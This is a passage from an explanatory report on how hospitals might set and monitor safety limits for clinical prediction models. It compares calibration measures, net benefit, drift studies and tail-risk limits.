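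Repeated scoring can hide how small a sample is. The sepsis score in Kopanitsa's study produced 410,000 predictions for 26,000 patients, about 16 each, which reduce the noise far less than predictions for 410,000 different patients would. A written limit on ECE should therefore state the number of patients and the grouping. The hospital can then find the noise level for its own case by simulating many data sets, with outcomes drawn from the model's predictions as if they were all correct, and computing the ECE of each.

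### Other ways to measure calibration

The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of cases that occurred by the number the model predicted, which is the sum of all the predicted risks. A ratio below 1 means that the model overestimates risk on average. The ratio can be calculated without sorting predictions into groups, and it shows the direction of the error, which ECE does not. But a model can have a perfect ratio and still be badly wrong for every patient. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of tools that predict complications of surgery, gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100 per cent for patients whose real risk is 75 per cent, and near 0 for patients whose real risk is 25 per cent. If the two groups of patients are the same size, the ratio is 1 and the ECE is about 0.25.

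The calibration slope does detect this fault. An analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log odds of the predictions, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. An equal shift in every patient's log odds, however large, does not change the slope. In the ward where every risk doubled, the slope is 1.11, which looks acceptable, while the observed-to-expected ratio is 2. Stevens and Poppe, in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, traced the statistic to a paper that described it as a measure of "spread" and did not mention calibration. They showed that a slope of 1 can occur with good or bad calibration.

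Analysts report the calibration slope with a measure of average calibration, such as the ratio of observed to expected events, and both can vary widely between hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 that was tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its pooled observed-to-expected ratio was 0.65 and its pooled slope was 0.50. In a new group, the ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.23, about four predicted deaths for each real one, to 1.89, nearly two real deaths for each predicted one. A single calibration limit for all hospitals using that model would therefore be a poor guide to its safety at any one of them.

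The integrated calibration index replaces the groups with a smooth curve of observed frequency against predicted risk, and averages the absolute distance between the curve and the predictions. This avoids arbitrary group boundaries, but the analyst must still decide how flexible to make the curve. A very flexible curve follows chance variation and gives a perfectly calibrated model a positive score, while an inflexible one smooths out real errors that affect a narrow range of risks.

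Another remedy is to square the gaps, because noise adds a known amount to the squared gap, which can then be subtracted. In the example of patients with a predicted risk of 13 per cent and a true risk of 10, the average squared gap in groups of 100 is 0.0018. Half of this is noise, and subtracting it leaves 0.0009, whose square root is the correct gap of 0.03. Such debiased estimates can be negative when a model is well calibrated, and they still miss errors that cancel out within a group. Squaring also gives large gaps more weight, so a limit set for ordinary ECE would not apply.

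### Errors that change treatment

All these measures can weight two errors equally when only one of them affects a patient. This can happen, for example, when a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10 per cent.

| Predicted risk | True risk | Contribution to ECE | Treatment from the prediction | Treatment from the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 60% | 5 points | Yes | Yes |
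| 7% | 12% | 5 points | No | Yes |

Only the error at 7 per cent changes who is treated, because it puts patients with a true risk of 12 per cent below the hospital's treatment threshold of 10 per cent. A hospital that treats at 10 per cent has implicitly decided that one missed case is as bad as nine needless treatments, which is the same weighting that net benefit uses. Treating none of 100 such patients misses 12 cases, which is as bad as 108 needless treatments, while treating all of them leads to 88 needless treatments. The error therefore does as much harm as 20 needless treatments per 100 patients, whereas the error at 65 per cent does none.

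Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove a general version of this. They score a needless treatment as t and a missed case as 1 − t, where t is the decision threshold. A hospital that acts on the model's predictions then loses at most the ECE per patient, compared with the best possible use of the same predictions. The bound uses the true ECE, calculated at each predicted value, not an estimate from ten groups.

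The guarantee supports using ECE as a safety measure because it holds for every decision threshold, but it is loose. In the ward where every risk doubled, the ECE was 0.038, but the loss from acting on the wrong predictions at a threshold of 10 per cent was zero, because patients with a true risk of 4 per cent were still below the threshold and those at 40 per cent were still above it. There were 18 extra cases of sepsis among untreated patients, but even with perfect predictions the hospital would not have treated those patients unless it had lowered its decision threshold.

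A team could instead measure calibration only among patients whose predictions are near the decision threshold, for example from 5 to 15 per cent. This is more relevant to treatment decisions but leaves fewer patients to measure. If 100 of a month's 1,000 patients fall in that range, chance alone will produce a gap of about 2.4 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. The range also has to be wide enough to include patients whose predictions have moved well away from their true risks.

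### Measures that are both testable and actionable

Rossellini and colleagues say a calibration measure should be testable and actionable. Testable means that a finite amount of data can show whether a model is close to calibrated, and actionable means that a small value guarantees good decisions. ECE is actionable, but for most models it is not testable.

A sepsis version of one of their examples shows how grouping predictions can hide calibration error. Suppose 10 per cent of patients will develop sepsis, and a model predicts 9.9 per cent for each of them and 10.1 per cent for everyone else. If staff treat patients with a predicted risk of at least 10 per cent, they will treat everyone except those who will develop sepsis. The true ECE is 0.18, because the observed frequency of sepsis is 100 per cent among patients with the lower prediction and zero among the rest. But an analyst who groups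 together all predictions between 5 and 15 per cent will find an average prediction of 10.08 per cent and an observed frequency of 10 per cent, and will report an ECE below 0.001.

No real model behaves like this, but if predictions can take any value between 0 and 1, no finite data set can rule out a similar pattern on a finer scale. Rossellini and colleagues prove that a procedure that guarantees a low ECE for any data must produce models that give most patients one of a limited number of distinct predictions. A hospital could meet this condition by rounding predictions, for example to whole percentages. The model would then have at most 101 distinct predictions, and the hospital could estimate its ECE if enough patients received each one. Many of those values will have very few patients, though, so the noise problem remains.

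Distance from calibration, an alternative from earlier work, is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. A hospital can estimate it, but a small distance does not guarantee good decisions. In the example above, changing every prediction to 10 per cent produces perfect calibration, so the distance is at most 0.001, even though the model's decisions are nearly as bad as possible.

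Rossellini and colleagues propose Cutoff Calibration Error as a compromise. For every possible range of predicted risks, the analyst takes the difference between the observed and predicted numbers of cases and divides it by the total number of patients in the data. The error is the largest result over all ranges. If a model errs in the same direction for everyone, as in the ward with doubled risks, this error equals the ECE. Otherwise it is lower, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a range.

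Cutoff Calibration Error gives a narrower guarantee for decisions than ECE does. Using the predictions as they stand adds a loss of at most twice the Cutoff Calibration Error, but only compared with rules that never treat a lower-scoring patient while leaving a higher-scoring one untreated. That restriction is reasonable for hospitals. Rossellini and colleagues point out that nobody would take an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain was between 20 and 50 per cent. In 100 runs of their simulation, each fitting a simple model to 500 cases, low values of ECE and Cutoff Calibration Error were associated with small decision losses, while distance from calibration had little relation to those losses.

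The proof that Cutoff Calibration Error is testable is less useful in practice. With 95 per cent confidence, the estimate lies within about 22.4 divided by the square root of the number of patients of the true value. For 1,000 patients that margin is 0.71, which rules out almost nothing, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 200,000 patients. The actual noise is much smaller than this worst case. For 1,000 patients at a risk of 10 per cent, a perfectly calibrated model would show a Cutoff Calibration Error of about 0.015, compared with 0.024 for ECE in ten groups. Even with this lower noise, a fixed limit would still mean different things at different hospitals.

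*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) extends the comparison to every possible use of the predictions, even the umbrella rule. Cutoff Calibration Error then provides a guarantee only after a transformation that slows estimation, so halving the estimation error takes eight times as many patients instead of four. The paper proposes a new measure, SCDL, with guarantees for these wider comparisons when decisions follow a particular response rule. In its experiments, SCDL had the least variable estimates in most settings. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) claims both properties for another measure, rankECE. These results may help a hospital choose what to measure, but a guarantee that decision losses stay below the measured error does not determine how much loss is tolerable.

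### Averages, worst groups and tails

ECE is an average over patients, so a small error for everyone and a large error for a few can produce the same value. For 1,000 patients, the ECE is 0.02 if every prediction is off by 2 percentage points, or if 950 predictions are perfect and 50 are off by 40 points. Cutoff Calibration Error has a similar weakness, since a value of 0.01 permits an average error of 20 points in a range of predictions that contains 5 per cent of patients.

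A team that wants to protect small groups of patients from large errors could limit the calibration gap in the worst group, or the CVaR of the gap across patients. At a tail level of 0.95, the CVaR is 0.02 when all 1,000 patients are 2 points off and 0.40 when 50 of them are 40 points off. Both measures are harder to estimate reliably, because the largest measured gap is usually due to chance. With ten groups of 100 patients at a risk of 10 per cent, the largest measured gap for a perfectly calibrated model averages 5.6 points. CVaR at 0.95 gives the same figure, because the worst 5 per cent of patients all belong to one group.

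Grouping patients by predicted risk may also hide the patients with the largest errors. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10 per cent for two kinds of patient in equal numbers, but one kind has a true risk of 5 per cent and the other 15 per cent. The overall rate is 10 per cent, so the expected calibration error is zero. The hospital finds the error only if it checks calibration separately for each kind of patient, which means deciding in advance which characteristics to check, such as age, sex, ethnicity or ward.

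ECE is noisy in small subgroups because calculating it splits the patients into even smaller groups. If 50 patients each have a 10 per cent risk and are split into ten groups of five, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an average ECE of about 0.12. Comparing the overall predicted and observed rates reduces the noise to about 0.033, but no longer shows whether the error is among high or low predictions. A hospital that applies one ECE limit to all patients and to each minority will find most of its apparent breaches in the smallest minorities, even if the model is equally accurate for everyone.

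### Calibration drift in hospital models

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) describes seven models that predicted sudden kidney damage during a hospital stay. They were built with data from patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, and each was tested on the following nine years. Van Calster and colleagues give the AUC as roughly 0.75 throughout, while the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 per cent. All seven models overestimated risk. The overestimation grew in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network, so two models with the same task and the same patients may need review at different times. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) is a similar study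 of models that predicted death within 30 days. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, reports that calibration drifted in that study too.

These changes look small on the ECE scale. If a kidney model had still predicted an average risk of 7.7 per cent after nine years, when the true rate was 6.2 per cent, the average gap would have been only 1.5 percentage points. EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, is a more extreme case. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, it predicted an average risk of 5.6 per cent, and 4.1 per cent of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6 per cent, and 2.8 per cent died. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

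By then, EuroSCORE was predicting 2.7 deaths for each one that occurred. Its average predicted mortality was 4.8 percentage points above the observed rate. If the model overestimated risk at every level, its ECE was 0.048, which a limit of 0.05 would have allowed. The observed-to-expected ratio of 0.37 shows the failure much more clearly, which is a strong reason to add a relative measure wherever the outcome is rare.

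Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, studied its successor, EuroSCORE II, alongside five new models. They used data from 227,087 UK operations from 2012 to 2019, which had a death rate of 2.76 per cent. They trained the new models on operations up to 2016 and tested all six models on later ones. Overall performance declined in every model, and EuroSCORE II performed worst. Each model got worse on at least three of five measures, one of which was 1 − ECE.

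The study is better evidence that performance drifts than of how far calibration drifts. Dong and colleagues' main score is the geometric mean of the five measures, so it would fall by only 0.2 per cent if ECE doubled from 0.01 to 0.02. Their confidence interval for the best model, 0.728 to 0.729, is also implausibly narrow for a test set with about 70,000 operations and so few deaths. It probably describes the average of their 1,000 bootstrap samples rather than the uncertainty about future patients. The test data cover 42 hospitals over 27 months, an average of about 62 operations and fewer than two deaths per hospital per month, which is too few for a hospital of that size to compute a useful monthly ECE.

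Kopanitsa's four systems show faster changes. The table compares their performance before deployment with the period after the sixth month of use.

| System | AUC before | AUC after month 6 | Slope before | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
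| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The system that used scans is a partial exception to the pattern, since it lost more of its AUC than any other system and less of its slope. A hospital that monitored only calibration would have underestimated the problem with that system.

Kopanitsa also reports that the sepsis score's calibration intercept fell from 0.01 to −0.41 in the later period. Analysts compute intercepts in two ways. If they hold the slope at 1, an intercept of −0.41 means that the real odds of sepsis were about two-thirds of the predicted odds, so a prediction of 7 per cent would correspond to a true risk of about 5 per cent. If they estimate the intercept together with the slope of 0.69, the same prediction corresponds to a true risk of 10 per cent. With a decision threshold of 10 per cent, that patient could safely go untreated under the first method but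 would be borderline under the second, so a plan that sets a limit on the intercept should state which method it uses.

Moving a model to a new hospital can worsen its calibration more than years of drift. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioactive iodine. In patients from another centre, the model's AUC was close to 0.90, but its calibration slope was 0.304 and its observed-to-expected ratio was 0.613. If a safety limit were based on the change in calibration from the original site, the model would exceed it on the first day.

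Some monitoring methods detect changes in calibration error instead of comparing it with a fixed limit. In *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020) maintain a calibration curve and adjust it slightly after each new outcome. Their system then compares recent errors with older ones, over a window whose length adapts to the data, and raises an alert when miscalibration increases. It also selects recent data for updating the model, and in simulations most of that data came from after the drift began. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where Davis and colleagues developed the system, explains that updating models on a fixed schedule is inefficient and sometimes harmful. A detector of this kind doesn't need a limit on ECE, but it would miss a model that was badly calibrated from the start and stayed that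 way.

Calibration can also drift without making a model less useful. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at different hospitals. AUC stayed stable over the years while calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but the shifts did not affect the models' clinical utility, measured by net benefit. With an ECE limit strict enough to catch those shifts, staff would have had to investigate models that were still as useful for decisions as before.

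## Deriving a threshold from the decisions it protects

Calibration can drift without making a model less useful, so a hospital needs to know what a given error costs its patients before it can set a sensible limit. One way to find out is to start from treatment decisions. The argument runs as follows:

1. A prediction matters to a patient through the decision it changes.
2. The decision threshold expresses how many needless treatments the hospital would accept to avoid one missed case.
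3. The hospital can therefore tolerate an error in the predictions if it can tolerate the missed cases and needless treatments that follow from it.

A decision threshold of 10 per cent implies that one missed case is as bad as nine unnecessary treatments. At that threshold, treating and not treating are equally good, so the benefit to the one patient in ten whom treatment helps must equal the total burden on the other nine. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer was at least 20 per cent. For him, a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

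Net benefit uses this exchange rate to combine correct and needless treatments in one number. For n patients and a decision threshold t:

Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10 per cent. Each false positive then counts for one ninth of a true positive.

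| | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before drift | 80 | 200 | 0.058 |
| Model after drift | 65 | 150 | 0.048 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since the drift, the hospital has had 15 more missed cases and 50 fewer needless treatments per 1,000 patients. The net effect is as bad as losing about 9 true positives or adding 85 needless treatments. If the only change is that the model stopped flagging 65 patients it used to flag, 23 per cent of them had the disease, although the model now puts each patient's risk below 10 per cent.

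### Repair and withdrawal levels

A hospital can derive two safety thresholds from net benefit. The repair level is the loss of net benefit at which recalibrating the model becomes worthwhile. The withdrawal level is the net benefit of the fallback, because below that point patients would be better off without the system.

In the example, if the fallback is to treat everyone or no one, the model is still far above the withdrawal level after drift. Switching it off would lose the equivalent of 48 true positives per 1,000 patients to avoid a loss of 9, so a plan that suspends the system as soon as its performance drops noticeably would do more harm than the drift.

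The repair level depends on how many patients will benefit. Suppose a hospital sees 12,000 patients a year, expects a recalibration to last a year, and judges the costs of staff time and testing to be equal to the value of finding 24 more cases. Its repair level is a loss of 24 / 12,000, or 0.002. With the same costs but only 1,200 patients a year, the repair level would be 0.02, and the hospital would be right to leave the drift in the example alone.

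Only the part of the loss that recalibration can recover counts towards the repair level. Recalibration changes the predicted risks but usually keeps patients in the same order, so it can recover the whole loss if the model still ranks patients as well as before. If the model has become worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones, the hospital may need to replace it.

Researchers have often called miscalibration harmful only when it makes a model worse than treating everyone or no one. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, object that a model can beat both defaults and still lose a good deal of benefit that recalibration would restore. They recommend considering recalibration whenever it could "meaningfully" improve clinical utility, but do not specify how large the improvement has to be. A calculation like the one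 above can supply a figure.

The withdrawal level is zero in the example because the disease rate is no higher than the decision threshold, so treating everyone is no better than treating no one. When a disease is more common, treating everyone can be almost as good as using a model. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, analyse ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous and helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Of 894 women, 434 had cancer. At a decision threshold of 10 per cent, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44, only slightly more than the 0.43 that the same counts give for advanced surgery on everyone. ADNEX could therefore lose only a little net benefit before surgeons would do better to ignore it.

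ADNEX was also badly calibrated in these women, with 23 per cent more cancers than it predicted. Its average prediction was about 9 percentage points too low, so its ECE must have been at least 0.09. It still beat both defaults at every decision threshold from 5 to 40 per cent, so an ECE limit of 0.05 would have rejected a model that improved decisions.

Treating everyone or treating no one is also often the wrong comparison, because few hospitals would do either if a model failed. Most would go back to clinical judgement or an older score. If, without the model, doctors in the first example would find 60 cases and treat 120 patients needlessly, their net benefit is 0.047, and the model after drift is barely worth keeping.

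### Turning the two levels into a limit on calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues proved that the loss from bad decisions cannot exceed the ECE, so a limit on lost net benefit can be converted into a limit on ECE. In units of net benefit, the loss is at most ECE / (1 − t), where t is the decision threshold. To guarantee a loss below 0.002 at a threshold of 10 per cent, the true ECE has to stay below 0.0018.

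That limit has a clear justification, but a hospital could not apply it. Even if the model was perfectly calibrated and every patient had a risk of 10 per cent, chance would produce an average ECE of 0.0018 in a window of about 180,000 patients, or 15 years of this hospital's patients. The withdrawal level gives a more practical figure. If the model still ranks patients as well as before, an ECE below 0.052 guarantees that it does better than treating everyone or no one. This figure is close to 0.05 only by coincidence, and it would change with the disease rate, the decision threshold and the quality of the model. A model can also exceed such a limit and remain useful, as ADNEX shows.

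Monitoring net benefit directly avoids this conversion, but in a window of 1,000 patients its standard error for one model is about 0.009, as large as the whole loss in the example. A hospital can reduce this noise by running a recalibrated version, fitted on earlier patients, alongside the current one and monitoring the difference in net benefit. That difference depends only on the patients the two versions classify differently, so its standard error is about 0.004.

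### What miscalibration does to net benefit

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, tested how calibration affects decisions in simulations of 500,000 patients each. They varied how common the event was and how well the model separated patients with the event from those without it, then distorted the predicted risks without changing the order in which they ranked patients. Miscalibration always reduced net benefit, but by less when the model separated patients well.

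The direction of the error determined whether a distorted model did worse than the default policies of treating everyone or treating no one. A model that underestimated risk could do worse than treating everyone if the decision threshold was below the event rate, because it left out patients who would have been treated under that policy. One that overestimated risk could do worse than treating no one if the threshold was above the event rate. Predictions that were too close to the average reduced net benefit but never made a model worse than either default.

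Net benefit was least sensitive to miscalibration when the decision threshold was close to the event rate. A model's advantage over the better default is also greatest there. The example with 100 cases and a threshold of 10 per cent therefore tolerates an unusual amount of miscalibration, and its gap between drift and withdrawal is wider than a hospital should usually expect.

In one case study, miscalibration made a testicular cancer model harmful at some decision thresholds. After chemotherapy, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain cancer, but the operation does no good if the tissue is benign. Van Calster and Vickers built a model to predict benign tissue from 150 patients in Norway and tested it on 315 in Indiana, where benign tissue was about half as common. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the calibration slope was 0.53. The model was worse than one of the two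 defaults at thresholds up to 15 per cent and from 65 to 90 per cent, but it was still useful in between. Recalibration removed the harm, but it used the same Indiana patients as the test, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

In another example from their paper, a version of the Framingham score overestimated the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease in British patients, whose actual risk was 6.6 per cent for women and 8.7 per cent for men. Using the score became harmful at decision thresholds of around 20 per cent and higher. Doctors who treated at a much lower risk could have used the same score without that harm, but a calibration limit that ignores the decision threshold would give the same result for both uses.

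### Uncertainty and the value of more data

A hospital has only an estimate of net benefit, so it may withdraw a useful system or keep a harmful one. Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, show how to calculate the expected loss of net benefit from that uncertainty. They used 500 patients from a large trial to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The threshold for more aggressive treatment was a predicted risk of 2 per cent. The model had a net benefit of 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everyone, a difference of 0.0020 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.0050 to 0.0055).

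They then drew 10,000 new samples from the 500 patients. The model did better in 75.9 per cent of them, and treating everyone did better in the rest. Knowing which was better for each sample, and using it, would have raised the average net benefit by 0.0005, which is the expected value of perfect information. Across the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, that gain is equivalent to 400 more true positives or 19,600 fewer needless treatments.

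A conventional significance test would show no clear difference between using the model and treating everyone, but doctors still have to decide what to do with the next patient. Under the value-of-information approach, they use the option with the higher expected net benefit and collect more data if the data are worth more than they cost. For a given amount of uncertainty, new data are worth most when the system is close to its withdrawal level, because they are most likely to change the decision there.

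*Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) applies the same idea to the data used to develop a model, and *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) extends it to the gain from a validation study of a given size. A hospital could use this kind of calculation to choose its monitoring window, but it would have to allow for drift. Sadatsafavi and colleagues assume a representative sample of the target population, and last year's patients may no longer represent that population.

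### Whose exchange rate, and who follows it

Net benefit depends on an exchange rate between true and false positives, and reasonable people disagree about what it should be. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries gave decision thresholds ranging from 5 to 40 per cent. The table applies that range to the 1,000 patients in the earlier example. The hospital keeps its alert at the same score, so the numbers of true and false positives stay the same and only the relative value people place on them changes.

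| Decision threshold that fits the person's values | Needless treatments worth one case | Before drift, per 1,000 | After drift, per 1,000 | Better default, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 69 | 57 | 53 (treat everyone) |
| 10% | 9 | 58 | 48 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 30 | 28 | 0 (treat no one) |
| 40% | 1.5 | −53 | −35 | 0 (treat no one) |

For someone who would treat at a 5 per cent risk, drift has removed most of the model's advantage over treating everyone. At 20 per cent, there is little reason to repair the model. At 40 per cent, the model was harmful from the start, and drift has improved it because it now causes fewer needless treatments. The same drift may therefore call for repair, no action or withdrawal, depending on whose values the hospital uses.

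Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, point out that physicians' judgements tend to differ from those of patients, whose views ultimately matter more. They also show how to derive a decision threshold from stated harms. For ADNEX, they estimate that 95 per cent of women with a missed cancer die or suffer severe illness, compared with 15 per cent of those whose cancer is found, so finding a cancer reduces that risk by 80 percentage points. They estimate that unnecessary surgery causes severe complications in 5 per cent of women. The resulting threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6 per cent, which is lower than the 10 per cent surgeons commonly use. Because these estimates are written down, a patient panel could challenge any of them.

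Hospitals rarely record their reasoning in this way. The Epic Deterioration Index, which warns staff that a ward patient may be getting worse, runs in hundreds of hospitals, yet *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* describes the best score for triggering an intervention as unclear. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, report that Stanford Hospital chose an alert score of 65 because precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of cases caught) were at their best there, at 20 per cent. Stanford's exchange rate depends on the patients exactly at that cut-off. Their risk is lower than the average for everyone above it, so the exchange rate is not the four false alerts per correct one that 20 per cent precision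 implies.

Even a documented cut-off may reflect something other than the harm to patients. In *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, the researchers aimed to catch 80 per cent of cases but chose a cut-off of 0.05, which caught 76 per cent, because an earlier tool had raised so many false alarms that clinicians stopped paying attention. That cut-off would normally imply that one missed case is as bad as 19 false alarms, but here it mostly reflects how many alarms the staff could tolerate. By contrast, *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* states that its threshold, fixed in advance, treats the benefit of a correct alarm as about 11 times the harm of a false one.

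For Epic's sepsis model, the exchange rate is even harder to recover. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* warns that the model's score is not an absolute probability, so an alert at 14 does not mean that staff act at a risk of 14 per cent. The withdrawal level still allows a simple check, because a system beats treating no one if the share of flagged patients who have the condition is above the decision threshold. When Wong and colleagues set the alert to catch 60 per cent of cases, that share ranged from 13 per cent at Michigan to 26 per cent at Oregon. All four sites would pass with a decision threshold of 10 per cent, but Michigan would fail at 20 per cent. The true threshold is probably closer to 10 per cent, because an alert prompts an assessment rather than a course of antibiotics, but nobody can settle the question until the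 hospitals say how much of a burden a false alert is to them.

Net benefit also assumes that staff treat every patient the model flags. At Stanford, an alert led to a structured meeting between nurse and physician, with no specific action required. With another sepsis model, COMPOSER, nurses answered just over half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. If staff in the 1,000-patient example acted on a random 60 per cent of alerts, drift would reduce net benefit by the equivalent of 5.7 true positives instead of 9.4. If they acted on 80 per cent of the correct alerts and 40 per cent of the false ones, the reduction would be 9.8. Assuming full compliance can therefore make drift look more or less serious than it is, so a hospital has to measure what staff do after an alert.

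A more direct approach is to estimate the effect of the alerts on patients. Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose scores were just above and just below 65, who should have been alike apart from the alert. They estimated that the alert and meeting together reduced emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points. Even with 22 months of data, the confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points. The method can therefore support a decision to keep a system, but it is too imprecise to detect monthly drift.

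Successful treatment can also distort the count. Suppose treatment prevents the disease in 20 of the 80 patients whom the model correctly flagged before the drift. The record will show 60 true positives and 220 false positives, and net benefit will appear to fall from 0.058 to 0.036. This apparent loss, caused entirely by successful treatment, is larger than the real loss from the drift.

### Limiting the tail as well as the average

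Suppose one system shortens the lives of 1,000 patients by 0.02 years each, or about a week. Another shortens one patient's life by 20 years and leaves the other 999 unharmed. The average loss is 0.02 life-years for both systems, but CVaR at 0.95 is 0.02 for the first and 0.4 for the second. A CVaR limit of 0.1 would therefore allow the first system and forbid the second.

Expected utility theory, which ranks options by the probability-weighted average of how good or bad their outcomes are, gives a reason to reject the tail limit. If losing 20 years is more than 1,000 times as bad as losing a week, the hospital should assign it a larger loss, and the system that spreads the harm will then have the lower average loss. If it is exactly 1,000 times as bad, the two systems are equally bad and there is nothing for the tail limit to correct. In both cases the average already accounts for severity,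 so adding the limit would count it twice.

The double counting can worsen the prospects of every patient the limit is meant to protect. Suppose an improvement reduces the single large loss from 20 life-years to 15. CVaR is now 0.3, which is still above the limit, although the system takes 5 fewer life-years in total than the one that takes a week from everybody. Before anyone knows who the unlucky patient will be, each of the 1,000 has an expected loss of 0.015 life-years, compared with 0.02 under the other system. If they care only about expected life-years, they would all choose the system that the hospital has ruled out.

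Net benefit can also account for aversion to a terrible outcome without a tail limit. Van Calster and Vickers describe a patient who wants to be sure that the risk of cancer is very low before forgoing further tests. For this patient, net benefit can be calculated at a lower decision threshold, which gives a missed cancer more weight.

This objection is sound if the loss already reflects severity, but net benefit gives every missed case the same weight. The 15 extra cases that the model misses after drift represent a total loss of 3 life-years if they are mild (0.2 each) and 60 if they are the most dangerous cases (4 each), yet net benefit falls by the same amount either way. A hospital that monitors only net benefit therefore needs some other check on severe harm, whether or not it accepts expected utility.

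Defenders of a tail limit can also reply that a loss matters more when it falls on someone who is already badly off, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism. A hospital that accepts this view has a reason to prefer spreading the harm, even if the total is somewhat larger. But CVaR picks out the patients with the largest losses, who may not be the worst off. A healthy person who loses 20 of 45 remaining years still has 25, while someone who loses six months of a remaining year has only six months left. CVaR also ignores everyone outside the tail, whereas prioritarians give everyone some weight, though less to the better off. Prioritarians would do better to weight losses more heavily for patients who are worse off and then average over all patients.

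Another reply is that some harm, such as death, is irreversible. Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that net benefit assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker, one who cares only about the expected result. A hospital whose patients could die while it waits for better data has some reason to be more cautious. This is a good reason to test a system thoroughly before deployment and to investigate individual deaths. It is a weaker reason to monitor CVaR, since the estimate will rise only after the harm has occurred.

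The most practical reply is that nobody knows the right loss scale. In the earlier comparison of two sepsis systems, a death counted for 100 points and a longer stay in intensive care for 10, and both systems had an average loss of 0.56. If a death should have counted for 300, system A, which caused the deaths, would have an average loss of 1.36, and the two systems would no longer be tied. A separate limit on severe harm would protect patients from a panel that set the figure for death too low, but a CVaR limit would carry over the panel's mistake because CVaR uses the same figure. System A's CVaR would be 11.2 on the original scale and 27.2 on the corrected one.

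The simpler limit suggested earlier for ranked harms, 2 patients in 1,000 with severe harm, avoids that problem because the panel only has to agree on which harms are severe. Applying it still requires comparing the system with the fallback. System A breaks the limit because it causes 4 deaths in every 1,000 patients. But if 6 in 1,000 would die from late treatment without any system, a hospital that switched system A off to protect its worst-affected patients would cause two more deaths per 1,000 patients.

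## Deriving a threshold from earlier performance, clinicians or tolerable risk

To derive a limit from treatment decisions, a hospital needs to decide how much of one harm it would accept to avoid another, and few hospitals have written this down. A limit can instead come from the system's own performance at approval, the error rate of clinicians, a risk that society tolerates elsewhere, or a conventional figure such as 95 per cent. The severe-error rate, the share of patients who come to severe harm because of the system's output, is convenient for comparing these approaches because it needs no severity scale beyond a definition of "severe". The approaches work in much the same way for CVaR and calibration error.

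### Performance at approval plus a margin

When a regulator approves a system, it judges that the benefits outweigh the harms at the system's current level of performance. A slightly lower level would not have changed that judgement. On this argument, the system can stay in use until its performance falls more than a fixed margin below its level at approval.

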